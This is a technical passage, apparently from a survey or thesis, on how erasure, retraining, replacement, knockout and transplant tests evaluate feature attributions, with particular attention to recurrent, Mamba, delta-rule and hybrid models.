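ROAR ("remove and retrain"), introduced in 2019, addresses the out-of-distribution objection by training a new model on altered inputs, so that the altered test inputs resemble its training data. The experimenter computes attributions for every training and test example and removes a fixed share of the features from each, starting with the highest-ranked. The experimenter then trains a new model on the altered training examples and measures its accuracy on the altered test examples. A larger fall in accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method.

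But the new model may work differently from the one that the attribution explains. Suppose the original relied only on "superb" and the attribution correctly marks only that word. Removing "superb" leaves "excellent" in the text. The new model can learn to use "excellent", so its accuracy stays high and the correct attribution gets a poor result.

Retraining also lets the model learn the answer from which pixels were erased. Rong and colleagues imagine a task in which the model has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, and the test blanks it out. The retrained model can then infer the answer from the position of the blank area. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, they trained a classifier only on the masks, which show which pixels an attribution selected but not what those pixels contained. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared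 with 85% for a classifier trained on the complete images.

Their analysis divides the information that an altered image $x'$ gives about the class $C$ into three parts, where $M$ is the mask:

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

Here $I$ measures shared information. The first term on the right is what the altered image reveals to someone who already knows the mask, which is what the test should measure. The second term is what the mask reveals by itself, and the third is what the mask adds for someone who has already seen the altered image. If every removed pixel has the same colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and all the information leaked by the mask in the second term counts toward the result.

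Rong and colleagues therefore made the removed pixels harder to detect. Their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. With retraining, the correlation between the rankings from the two removal orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61. The rankings were also similar with and without retraining, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders, so ROAD skips retraining and takes less than 1% of ROAR's computing time.

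Text can leak the class in the same way. If the test replaces the last word in most positive reviews with a marker, but replaces a middle word in most negative ones, a retrained model can learn to predict the class from the marker's position.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a problem that filling in the removed pixels does not solve. They blurred attribution maps before running the tests. Blurring uses neither the model nor the image, so it can't add information about what the model does. Yet it improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons using ROAR and 78 of 81 using ROAD, probably because blurring the maps makes the tests remove pixels in connected patches, which destroys more of the picture. On bird photographs, a retrained model was 71% accurate when half the image was removed as scattered random pixels, but only 28% accurate when half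 was removed as one random block.

They also prove the point with an example of two random bits, where the label always equals the first. An attribution points to one bit or the other, depending on the model. A rule that always points to the first bit contains no information about the model, but it gets a better ROAR result than the attribution because it always removes the bit that determines the label. ROAR rewards removing features that predict the label in the data, whether or not the original model used them. The experiments covered only images, but a similar bias in text might favour methods that select whole phrases.

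A less drastic approach is to fine-tune the existing model until it tolerates removals. Bhalla and colleagues do this for the parts of an image that carry no information about the class, while keeping the outputs close to the originals. F-Fidelity, which Basu and Chakraborty discuss, fine-tunes the model for the test, so the results describe the adapted model rather than the original. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* avoids this mismatch by including masked contexts when training the model that people will use, but this doesn't help with existing models.

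### Soft erasure

Zhao and Aletras keep the model unchanged and make the removals less abrupt. They leave every token in the text but set a random part of its embedding to zero. To measure comprehensiveness, they erase a larger share of the embedding for tokens with higher scores. A token with a score of 0.7 loses about 70% of its coordinates, and one with 0.1 loses about 10%. To measure sufficiency, they keep those shares and erase the rest. The test therefore uses all the scores and needs no cut-off.

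They evaluated each measure by how often it rated a real attribution above random scores for the same text. On average, soft comprehensiveness did so 52.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for the ordinary version. For sufficiency, the soft version did so 46.2% of the time and the ordinary version 34.9%. The soft versions are better, but even the best figure is barely more than half. The comparison also assumes that real attributions are usually more faithful than random scores, which is part of what the tests are meant to establish.

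A partly erased embedding is still an unusual input. Soft erasure also depends on the scale of the scores, since a method that gives high scores to many tokens erases more of the text than one that gives them to only a few. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), such differences can penalize methods unfairly. The paper corrects the soft measures for the amount of information each method is expected to lose.

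### Replacements from a language model

Another way to avoid unnatural text is to have a language model write something plausible in place of the removed tokens. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use a separate model as an editor, in the following steps:

1. Mask the 10% of tokens with the highest attribution scores.
2. Have the editor fill the gaps with text that suits the second most likely label.
3. Run the original model on the edited text and check whether its prediction changes.
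4. If it does not, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

A method does better if the editor needs fewer tokens to change the prediction. On film-review sentences with the fine-tuned Gemma, one of the editors needed an average of 33.5% of the tokens when they were chosen by gradient size and 44.6% when they were chosen at random. Integrated Gradients did no better than random, at 45.7%, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh approximated its path with only five steps. With the instruction-following model, no method consistently beat random choice on news articles.

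The edited texts are much closer to the model's training data, and the three editors produce similar rankings of the methods. But an edit adds evidence for another label, so replacing "superb" with "dreadful" tests whether the model responds to "dreadful" in that position, not how much "superb" contributed. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that the editor may change the prediction by exploiting a shortcut in the model. They tested only classification, and generating replacements for long texts takes a lot of computation.

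Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, give a multilingual model the same sentences in two languages and check whether matching words get similar scores. The test removes no words and translations are natural text, so the out-of-distribution objection applies much less. However, a method that always highlights nouns would also give similar scores in both languages, whatever the model did.

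### Why occlusion does well on erasure tests

The occlusion score of token $i$, $p(x) - p(x_{\setminus i})$, is also the comprehensiveness of that token alone. If a test removes one token in the same way that occlusion did, no other method can score higher, because occlusion ranks first the token whose removal lowers $p$ the most. This guarantees occlusion's success on the test, so that success is not evidence of faithfulness.

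Occlusion's advantage is no longer guaranteed when a test removes several tokens at once. If either "superb" or "excellent" alone is enough to keep the model's output unchanged, occlusion gives each word a score of zero. It may then rank both last, even though removing them together has the largest effect.

Related methods also benefit, though less directly. LIME runs the model on many altered versions of a text and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. DeYoung and colleagues compared it with gradients and attention on seven datasets, using models that all contained an LSTM. LIME had the best comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency on six of them. When the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, its average comprehensiveness was 0.437, compared with 0.180 for gradients and 0.081 for random scores. LIME may well be the best predictor of what happens when words are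 removed, since it learns from examples with words removed. These results don't show whether it also gives a better account of how the model processed the intact text.

To avoid circular evidence, a test has to alter the text differently from the attribution method. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's test comes closer to this, because their occlusion method scores a token by setting its embedding to zero, while the test rewrites the words. On film-review sentences, the same editor needed 35.5% of the tokens for the fine-tuned model when occlusion chose them and 44.6% when they were chosen at random. For the instruction-following model, it needed 40.8% and 44.8%. Occlusion therefore has some merit in these models, at least for predicting which words are worth changing.

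### What recent work recommends

Basu and Chakraborty recommend removing tokens in at least two ways, comparing every result with random sets of the same size, and treating disagreement between the two ways as uncertainty. They use deletion and a second procedure that replaces tokens with others from the same dataset, avoiding words that point to a particular label. They also take account of what the model predicts from an empty text:

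$$\text{share retained} = \frac{p(R) - p(\varnothing)}{p(x) - p(\varnothing)}$$

In one example, a model gives a review a 0.78 probability of being positive, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72, so the two words retain 79% of the increase over the empty text. If random words fill the gaps, the probability is 0.61 and the two words retain 39% of the increase.

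One study tested attention and gradient scores in seven language models on four English datasets. When tokens were deleted, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and score type did worse than random tokens. Most of these used gradients, which often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of the sentence. Without the random comparison, such failures can look like successes, because removing almost anything harms the output. In a separate test that removed steps from a model's written reasoning, comprehensiveness and the random comparison led to different conclusions in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those only comprehensiveness was favourable. One set of steps had a comprehensiveness of 0.86 but beat only about 20% of random sets.

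Changing how tokens were removed completely changed some verdicts. For Llama 3.2 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention's win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. On long film reviews, the same model's win rate rose from 71.3% with deletion to 91.8% with replacement, probably because deletion leaves so little of a long text. Of the 28 combinations that used attention, five crossed the threshold for positive evidence when the removal method changed.

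Agreement between the two procedures is better evidence than either alone, but it isn't proof. Replacement produces strings such as "gorgeous a seductive an", which preserve the text's length but are hardly natural language, so both procedures could be biased in the same direction. The results also depend on the prompt. Shortening the instruction to GPT-2 reduced attention's win rate on film-review sentences from 72.7% to 43.4%.

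For images, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly reports ROAD alongside ordinary insertion and deletion, because the shape of the removed area can leak information. It also compares the attribution maps with object outlines, though this mainly measures plausibility. Song and colleagues recommend reporting each map's smoothness along with its ROAR result, so readers can see whether smoothness might explain the ranking.

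Not every study takes these precautions yet. The tests in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models* favoured the paper's own method in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets, but they used only one kind of replacement, so they don't show whether the result depends on that choice. The November 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests depend on different assumptions and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

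There is also little evidence of this kind for recurrent models. Six of Basu and Chakraborty's seven models are transformers, and the seventh, LFM2, combines attention with short convolutions, so none carries information across a long text in a recurrent state.

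## Why removing a token is harder to interpret in a recurrent model

In a recurrent model, a token affects how much of the earlier text the state keeps, and it may affect how later tokens change the state. The result of an erasure test therefore depends on which of these effects the experimenter removes along with the token.

### Four kinds of removal

"Remove token $j$" can mean at least four operations:

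1. Cut the token out, which makes the text one token shorter.
2. Replace it with something meant to be neutral, such as a padding token, a vector of zeros or the average vector of many tokens.
3. Keep the token in the text but block its write to the state, by setting $u_j$ to zero in every layer.
4. Block its write and also freeze every later gate at the value it had on the original text.

These operations can even give opposite signs for a token's effect. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0, and the output is its final value. Token E adds 8. Token J halves the state and then adds 4. Token K adds nothing, but its gate halves the state if information about J has reached K through a lower layer, and otherwise keeps three quarters of it. The neutral replacement for J keeps three quarters of the state and adds nothing.

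| What happens to J | State after each token | Effect of J on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original text) | 8, 8, 4 | |
| Cut out | 8, 6 | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| Replaced | 8, 6, 4.5 | 4 − 4.5 = −0.5 |
| Write blocked | 8, 4, 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Write blocked, later gates frozen | 8, 4, 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 |

Removing token J shows how the model would respond to a text that never contained it. Removal also brings E and K closer together, gives K a new neighbour and changes K's gate. Replacing J keeps the other tokens in their places, but it compares J with only one alternative, which has its own effect on the state.

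Blocking the write shows what would happen if the model processed J without storing its content. J still halves what E wrote, and K's gate can still change because J's content is missing. If the later gates are frozen as well, only J's content is missing, so the result shows how much of the final state J wrote, which is the fixed-gate score, 4 × 0.5 = 2. In a single layer, fixed-gate scores always pass a test of this fourth kind, just as occlusion always passes a test that removes one token in the same way. A method such as READ, which treats each block separately, could still fail it in a deep model.

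### What a cut does to earlier tokens

For a single layer, we can work out how the effect of a cut differs from the fixed-gate score. With token $j$, the state after step $j$ is $a_j h_{j-1} + u_j$. Without it, the state is still $h_{j-1}$. If the later gates and the readout do not change, the effect of token $j$ on the output is

$$D_j = q_T^{\top}\,(a_T \cdots a_{j+1})\,\big[\,u_j - (1-a_j)\,h_{j-1}\,\big]$$

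The part with $u_j$ is the fixed-gate score. The other part is what the token's own gate removed from the state left by earlier tokens. For J, both parts equal 2 and cancel, so the effect of −2 in the table comes entirely from K's gate, which rises from 0.5 to 0.75 when J is missing.

By this formula, a token that writes nothing still has an effect if its gate is below one. Suppose every gate is 0.9. Cutting five tokens multiplies the contribution of every earlier token by $1/0.9^5$, or 1.69. A write of size 1 made twenty steps before the end would contribute 0.21 to the final state instead of 0.12. If the five tokens wrote nothing, their fixed-gate scores are zero, yet cutting them changes the output. Tokens after the cut keep their old contributions, so earlier tokens also gain weight relative to later ones.

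Comparing the tokens a method selects with random sets of the same size, as Basu and Chakraborty recommend, only partly controls for this. Removing a random set shortens the text by the same amount, but each removal strengthens only the tokens before it, so a fairer comparison would also match the positions of the removed tokens.

In Mamba, the gates vary from token to token. Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024), in *DeciMamba*, write the total decay between token $j$ and the end of the text as

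$$\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} a_k = \exp\Big(A\sum_{k=j+1}^{T}\Delta_k\Big)$$

where $A$ is negative and $\Delta_k$ is the step size at token $k$. Cutting a token takes its step size out of the sum. If the step size is close to zero, the layer was already ignoring the token and the cut barely matters there. If it is large, the token both wrote a lot and erased a lot.

Two methods for helping Mamba models with long texts provide evidence that these effects can be large in real models. *LongMamba* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2025) makes the channels that carry information over long distances skip tokens with small step sizes. For a skipped token, it sets the gate to one and the write to zero, so the state passes through unchanged. *LAMB* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also skips tokens, but chooses which ones to keep by how much implicit attention they receive from the last 32 tokens of the prompt.

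On RULER, a set of long-context tasks, an ordinary Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 0.27 out of 100 with texts of 16,000 tokens. Skipping tokens raised this to 10.82 with the LongMamba rule and 33.96 with the LAMB rule. On one of the simplest retrieval tasks, the LAMB rule raised the score from 0 to 99. The model could already process the relevant tokens, but it lost the information from them as it read the rest of the text. An erasure test on such a text could give irrelevant filler a strongly negative effect because the filler weakened the memory of the answer. This problem is probably smaller for texts short enough for the model to handle normally.

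### Neutral replacements still update the state

Replacing a token avoids the change in distance. DeltaTrace, the attribution method of Liang and colleagues, replaces every token it explains with an end-of-sequence token and leaves the rest of the prompt and the response unchanged. But the layer still updates its state for the replacement token.

Even a vector of zeros can erase information from the state. Mamba computes the step size by applying the softplus function, $\ln(1+e^z)$, to a number $z$ that depends on the input. If the input is zero and the layer adds no constant, then $z = 0$ and the step size is $\ln 2$. With $A = -1$, the gate is $e^{-\ln 2} = 1/2$, so the zero vector would halve the state and add nothing to it. Real layers add a learned constant to $z$, so the gate could be higher or lower, but there is no reason to expect it to equal 1, the value that would leave the state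 unchanged.

Replacing the token with an average vector causes a similar problem, because the gate value for an average input generally differs from the average gate value. Suppose a sigmoid gate receives inputs of 0 and 6 for two tokens. The gate values are 0.50 and 1.00, which average 0.75, but the average input of 3 gives a gate value of 0.95. Using an end-of-sequence token instead might have a particularly strong effect, since a model trained on documents separated by that token may have learned to clear its state there.

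Removing a token can also change later gates. In an LSTM, it can alter every later gate in the same layer, whereas in Mamba it can alter distant gates only in upper layers. Liang and colleagues point out that in Gated DeltaNet the values, keys, queries and gates can all differ between the original and masked runs.

Small changes in many gates compound. If a removal raises each of the next hundred gates from 0.98 to 0.99, an earlier write keeps 37% of its size instead of 13%. The change in output would then include a large effect on other tokens' contributions. Freezing the gates excludes this effect, but also excludes any real influence the removed token had through them.

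### Neighbours and copies

Blocking a token's write may not keep its information out of the state. If the convolution before the recurrence is four positions wide, the next three tokens' writes also contain information from the blocked token.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes subtracting one token's direct contribution from a later state. Afterwards, Mamba-2.8b could often still refer to the token, in both copying and factual recall. An exact correction would also have to subtract the part of the token's contribution that its neighbours carried, which is hard to calculate because of the SiLU after the convolution.

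Parveen and Zia (2026), in *Certified, Not Explained*, tested which routes a token can take through a Mamba block. Their model rates lung nodules in CT scans, dividing each scan into 64 patches and closing off about two thirds of them with a learned mask. A closed patch could still affect the output through the convolution, the step size, a direct path around the recurrence, the output gate or the residual stream. With the mask held fixed, they replaced the closed patches with strong noise or with air and recorded the largest change in scores across 15 trained models.

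Masking every route except the convolution's input changed the scores by as much as 5.4. Setting a patch's step size to zero stopped the layer from updating its state at that position, but the patch still affected updates at neighbouring positions through the convolution. Masking only the convolution's input and leaving closed patches out of the final average changed the scores by exactly zero in all 15 models. In models with several blocks, the output gate and the residual stream also need masking, because they can carry information from the patch to the next block.

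That guarantee holds only while the mask is fixed. In an earlier version of the model, Parveen and Zia replaced the closed patches with air and let the model recompute its mask. Every closed patch reopened, and the scores for the nodule's features changed by 0.445 on average. The model ignored those patches under the original mask, but replacing them changed the mask.

Information can also travel further than the convolution's width by passing through the layers. In "Anna lost her keys, so she called a locksmith", a lower layer may link "she" to Anna, and upper layers can then write information about Anna to their states at "she". Blocking the write at "Anna" in those upper layers leaves this copy intact, while blocking it in the lower layers may prevent the copy from forming. Cutting "Anna" from the text removes the source of the copy but also changes how the model interprets "she".

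Experiments on factual recall in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* are consistent with this. The researchers replaced a token's input to the convolution and recurrence with an average vector, in ten neighbouring layers at a time. When they did this to the last token of a subject such as "Eiffel Tower" in very early layers, later layers could begin to compensate. The replacement also changed the states at every position between that token and the end of the prompt, so the paper makes no strong claim about what the final position does.

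### Overwriting in a delta-rule layer

In a delta-rule layer, a later token can overwrite what an earlier one stored. Suppose two tokens use the same unit-length key, with no general decay and full write strength ($\beta = 1$). The first writes 5 and the second writes 2. A later query that matches the key returns 2, because the second token removes the 5 before storing its own value. The fixed-gate scores, which count each token's new value as its write, are 0 for the first token and 2 for the second.

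If we delete the second token, nothing overwrites the 5 and the query returns 5. The second token's deletion effect is therefore 2 − 5 = −3, although it supplied the whole output. Splitting its update into two parts explains the difference:

| What happens at the second token | Query returns | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Normal update | 2 | |
| No erasure and no new value | 5 | −3 |
| Erasure only | 0 | 2 |
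| New value only | 7 | −5 |

The new value contributes 2 and the erasure contributes −5, which add up to the deletion effect of −3. The fixed-gate score includes only the new value's contribution.

Counting each token's correction as its write gives scores of 5 and −3 instead. The −3 matches the effect of deleting the second token, but the 5 doesn't match the effect of deleting the first, which is 0 because the second token would have erased the first token's value anyway. Complete scores must add up to the output, which is 2, but the two deletion effects add up to −3, so no pair of complete scores can match both.

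"Blocking the write" is ambiguous in such a layer, because the experimenter could block the whole update or only the new value. Some newer designs separate erasing from writing. *Gated DeltaNet-2* has a gate for each, and *FG2-GDN*, a variant in Sun, Hu and colleagues (2026), scales them separately. An experimenter can adjust either operation in any delta-rule layer by editing the code, but in these designs the model has learned to control them separately.

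Replacing the second token could give almost any result. A replacement with an unrelated key would leave the 5 in place, while one that wrote 0 under the same key would make the query return 0. The result also depends on which output the experimenter measures. If the text first gives Anna's address as Paris and later as Rome, deleting the second address should lower the probability of "Rome", so a test based on that probability would correctly count the second address as support for the answer. The effect in the numerical example is negative because the output is the stored number, which rises when the old value returns.

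Keys in real models usually overlap only partly. If the two keys have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and the query matches the first, the second token erases 36% of the 5 and adds 0.6 × 2, so the query returns 3.2 + 1.2 = 4.4. Deleting the second token raises the result to 5, so that token's effect is −0.6, although its fixed-gate score is 1.2. In Gated DeltaNet, with a general decay of 0.9, even a second token with an unrelated key would lower the result from 5 to 4.5.

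### How far back tokens can still matter

A distant token may have little effect because the model has mostly lost the information. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, proved an upper limit on how strongly the input at position $s$ can influence a layer's output at position $t$:

$$\left|\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s}\right| = O\!\left(e^{-\kappa (t-s)}\right), \qquad \kappa = \Theta\!\left(\log \frac{1}{a_{\max}}\right)$$

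Here $a_{\max}$ is the largest gate value. The limit falls exponentially with distance, but how much this matters depends on how close the gates can get to one. Over 1,000 tokens, a constant gate of 0.999 keeps 37% of a write, while a gate of 0.9 keeps effectively none of it. The theorem covers layers whose gates scale each coordinate separately by a number between zero and one, including Mamba's. It doesn't cover delta-rule layers, because their multipliers mix coordinates.

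Measurements on Mamba models of several sizes fit the theorem. Wang and colleagues found that the logarithm of the influence fell roughly linearly with distance, both before and during training. They also hid a false statement in long documents and asked models to retrieve it. Mamba-Codestral-7B did better when the statement was near the end, while the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a transformer, stayed about the same regardless of the statement's position.

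Ben-Kish and colleagues link this loss of early information to the length of the training texts. They trained a small Mamba model to retrieve a password from texts of 2,000 tokens, then tested it on texts of 16,000 tokens. In one of the layers that normally connect distant tokens, the implicit-attention weights from the first tokens to the last almost vanished. The summed step sizes in such layers had grown too large for information from the first tokens to persist.

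Channels within a layer also differ. *LongMamba* found that in a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, some channels covered only nearby tokens and others covered the whole 2,000-token training length. A cut in the middle of a text would therefore have little effect on an early token's trace in a short-range channel, where the trace is already gone, but could strengthen it noticeably in a long-range one. Models differ as well. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) reports that Mamba-1 relies heavily on the final token, while Mamba-2 spreads influence more evenly.

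Position can dominate the result of a removal. Wang and colleagues trained models to classify small images presented as sequences of 1,024 pixels, with a class token at the end. They then added noise to either the first or the last 32 pixels. The table gives the relative fall in accuracy:

| Model | Noise in the first 32 pixels | Noise in the last 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 2% | 81% |
| RWKV | 2% | 68% |
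| H3 (an earlier state-space model) | 0.03% | 13% |
| Transformer | 23% | 8% |

With noise at the end, Mamba's accuracy fell from 67.4% to 12.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The other 992 pixels were intact, so the noise probably did more than hide 32 pixels. It may have overwhelmed or erased the state's information about the rest of the image.

On a model like this, an attribution that always ranks the most recent tokens first could do very well in an erasure test, even though it uses no information about the particular input. Detecting this requires comparing a method with a ranking by recency, not just with random rankings. A low score for an early token may still be faithful, since the model may have lost the information.

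### How attention restores a route in hybrids

In a hybrid model, an attention layer can look up a token directly even if the recurrent layers no longer hold it. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, tested this in RecurrentGemma-2B by hiding a fact in a long text and asking the model for it. They blocked attention to the fact while the model processed the prompt and, separately, while it generated the answer.

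The unmodified model scored 50.3%. It scored 63.0% when the fact was hidden from attention only during the prompt, and 68.8% when all attention was switched off during the prompt. When the fact was hidden only during generation, the score fell to 3.7%. Blocking attention to the fact during the prompt did not prevent retrieval, because the attention layers could still retrieve the fact while the model wrote its answer. A test that blocked attention only during the prompt would wrongly suggest that the model did not need to attend to the fact.

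Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found another kind of compensation. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. In the intact model, one attention layer does most of the lookup, and the three recurrent layers before it supply the information about which key to look for. Removing those recurrent layers' output cut the attention layer's weight on the correct pair from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly in the main prompt format because later attention layers found the value.

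The damage did show in the model's confidence. Its preference for the correct value over an alternative, measured as the difference between their logits, fell from 23.8 to 11.6. An erasure test that measures only accuracy would have missed this. Zeng and colleagues also showed that the removed layers normally control the answer. When they transplanted those layers' output from a prompt about another key, the model returned that key's value in 99% of cases.

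Later layers compensate better in some models than in others. Removing the corresponding recurrent layers reduced accuracy to 0.06 in the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, but left it at 1.00 in the 27-billion-parameter one. In a 35-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its subnetworks for each token, accuracy fell to 0.34. So experimenters can't predict the amount of compensation from model size alone.

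Removing a component can show that it is necessary, but not that the other components contribute nothing. Michalak and Abreu found that retrieval in hybrids failed completely when they removed all the attention layers, but this doesn't establish their conclusion that retrieval depends exclusively on attention. In the models that Zeng and colleagues studied, removing just the first recurrent layer reduced retrieval accuracy to 0.05 or less, with every attention layer intact.

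### How much of this also applies to transformers

Transformers share many of these problems. Cutting a token from a transformer's input changes the distances between the remaining tokens, which usually affects attention. A neutral replacement has its own key and value. Higher layers can hold copies of a token's information at later positions, and they can compensate for damage to lower layers. Exact removal is also possible in both kinds of model. Parveen and Zia note that any network can ignore a token completely if it masks the token's input and leaves the token out of the readout.

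Removing a token changes the contributions of other tokens in attention layers too. Attention weights add up to one, so removing one token spreads its weight over the others. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. Removing a token with weight $w_j$ multiplies all the other weights by $1/(1-w_j)$. In a recurrent layer with a single gate $a_t$ at each step $t$, removing token $j$ multiplies the contributions of earlier tokens by $1/a_j$ and leaves those of later tokens unchanged.

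Even the overwriting example has a counterpart in attention. Suppose an attention layer stores the values 5 and 2 and gives the second a weight of 0.99. The output is 2.03, of which the second token contributes 1.98. Removing that token moves all the weight to the first, so the output becomes 5. The deletion effect is −2.97, almost the same as in the delta-rule layer. A large gap between a token's contribution and its deletion effect is therefore not evidence of a recurrent state.

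In a recurrent layer, a token that writes nothing to the state can still erase everything earlier tokens wrote, so removing it can change the output. In an attention layer with fixed queries and keys, removing a token with almost no weight changes almost nothing. A transformer can behave like the recurrent layer, but it needs more than one layer to do so, because information from the token first has to reach a later query, which then gives less weight to the earlier tokens.

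Transformers can also have positional biases. In the image experiment, the transformer was more sensitive to noise at the beginning than at the end, the reverse of Mamba. But its accuracy never fell as steeply as Mamba's did with noise in the last 32 pixels. Every gate below one shrinks the influence of earlier tokens on a recurrent model's state, while an attention layer doesn't have to reduce a token's influence each time the model processes another token.

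The other main difference is what an experimenter can still remove after the model has processed the text. An attention layer keeps a separate entry for each token in the KV cache, so an experimenter can stop one position from attending to another by setting a single attention score to minus infinity, without changing the other entries. In the overwriting example, the 5 would still be in the cache, where another query could find it, but the delta-rule layer has erased it. Subtracting the second token's fixed-gate term from the state would leave 0, because the subtraction doesn't restore what the token erased. To find the state without that token, the experimenter has to return to the state before it and rerun the rest of the text.

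## Intervening on gates and states inside the model

An experimenter can also leave the text alone and change something inside the model, such as a gate, part of a state or the link between two tokens. They then let the rest of the model run as usual and measure how the output changes. Every token keeps its place and its neighbours, which avoids some of the problems of erasure. But the result can depend on where the experimenter intervenes and what value they put there.

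### Cutting one link between tokens

A knockout stops one position in a layer from reading another token. In a Mamba-1 layer, each channel's output at position $i$ is a sum of implicit-attention entries $\tilde\alpha_{ij}$ multiplied by the tokens' contents $x_j$. Setting one entry to zero removes one term:

$$y_i' = y_i - \tilde\alpha_{ij}\,x_j$$

The experimenter does this in every channel of the layer. In Mamba-2, all the channels in a head share one matrix, so one zero per head is enough. The other entries stay the same, unlike the weights in an ordinary attention layer.

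A knockout leaves the layer's state unchanged, so positions after $i$ can still read token $j$'s write. The layer's gates also keep their values, so within one layer a knockout removes exactly the fixed-gate term. In the A R B example, cutting the link from R to the final position would change nothing, because R wrote nothing and its gate would still shrink A's contribution. Knockouts can therefore miss tokens that matter only through their gates.

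*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* applied this test to 672 factual prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that all the models in the main comparison completed correctly. In nine neighbouring layers at a time, the researchers cut the links to the last position from the subject ("Beats Music"), the relation ("is owned by"), the first token or the last token itself. They then measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. They compared Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba, a larger model of the Mamba-1 type, with the transformer GPT-2.

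In all of these models, cutting the subject's links in layers somewhat past the middle markedly lowered the probability. Mamba and GPT-2 therefore seem to bring information about the subject to the last position at a similar relative depth. But GPT-2 depended on the relation mainly in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models depended on it only in later ones. Unlike the Mamba models, GPT-2 also relied on the first token.

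The researchers then cut the subject's links in only a third of the channels at a time. Cutting them in the slowest-decaying third had nearly the same effect as cutting them in every channel, while cutting them in the fastest-decaying third had little or no effect. This fits the recurrence, since a fast-decaying channel has lost most of the subject by the end of the prompt.

In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, cutting the last token's link to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. This result is much harder to interpret. Taken as an attribution, it would mean that the last token was strong evidence against the correct answer, even though the model already gave that answer. The cut may instead have put the final layers in a condition that never occurred in training. The paper does not explain the result. It accepts that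 knockouts are unnatural interventions, but argues that effects confined to particular layers probably reflect specific missing information.

The number of layers knocked out also matters. A nine-layer window covers 37.5% of the smallest Mamba-1 model, and knockouts impaired that model much more than the larger ones. Shorter windows had smaller effects, perhaps because the same information also passes through neighbouring layers.

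A small effect doesn't show that a token was unimportant, because the knockout leaves other routes open. Later words may hold copies of the subject's information, and the convolution passes some of it to neighbouring tokens. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* blocked a token from all later positions, which closes more routes but gives less detail about where the information went.

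### Transplanting gates from another input

A transplant replaces a value inside the model with the value it had on a different input, called the donor. If the output then matches the donor's output, the transplanted value carried enough information to determine it. Zeroing the value can't show this, because it may just break the model.

Trędowicz and colleagues tried transplants with 40 pairs of video clips from each of two datasets. For each pair, they ran one clip through VideoMamba with some quantities frozen at the values they had for the other. As a check, they ran a clip with all the quantities frozen at its own values, which reproduced the original output to about one part in a million.

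In the table below, the first number in each cell is for Something-Something v2, which shows people handling objects, and the second is for Kinetics-400, which shows human activities.

| Frozen at clip A's values | Correlation with A's output | Correlation with B's output | Predicts A's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output gate, step size, write and readout vectors | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.11, 0.06 | 92%, 92% |
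| Output gate only | 0.98, 0.95 | 0.12, 0.07 | 88%, 92% |
| Step size, write and readout vectors | 0.16, 0.08 | 0.26, 0.32 | 2%, 0% |
| Write and readout vectors | 0.11, 0.05 | 0.76, 0.77 | 0%, 0% |
| Nothing | 0.10, 0.05 | 1.00, 1.00 | 2%, 2% |

The output gate alone was nearly always enough to transfer A's class. The step size, write vector and readout vector, which make the recurrence selective, almost never transferred it, but freezing them reduced the correlation with B's own output from 1.00 to about 0.3. How important these quantities seem therefore depends on whether we measure class transfer or the change in output.

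The result doesn't show that the class information originates in the gate. In the upper blocks, the model computes the gate from a residual stream that already contains what the lower blocks gathered from clip A, so transplanting the gate may transfer that information too. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) similarly warns that in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, replacing a whole residual vector can transfer several properties at once. But the model computes the step size from the same stream, and transplanting the step size didn't transfer the class, so the gate is clearly the stronger carrier of class information in these models.

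Trędowicz and colleagues use this experiment to defend READ's treatment of the gate as a fixed multiplier. They correctly point out that READ keeps the gate's actual values when it weights each patch's contribution, so it does not discard the part of the block that determines the class. But READ gives no credit to the patches that set the gate. If the gate carries most of the information about the class, a user would want to know which patches set it. The experiment doesn't show this, because it measured the predicted class and not the attribution map.

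### Different ways to disable the same heads

Even for a fixed set of components, the effect depends on how the experimenter disables them. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied the "state sink", a tendency of Mamba models to take unusually large steps at boundary tokens such as newlines and the marker that opens a text. They looked for Mamba-2 heads whose step-size input rose sharply at the opening marker but not at newlines or the other kinds of token they tested. These specialist heads made up about 5% of the heads in the 2.7-billion-parameter model.

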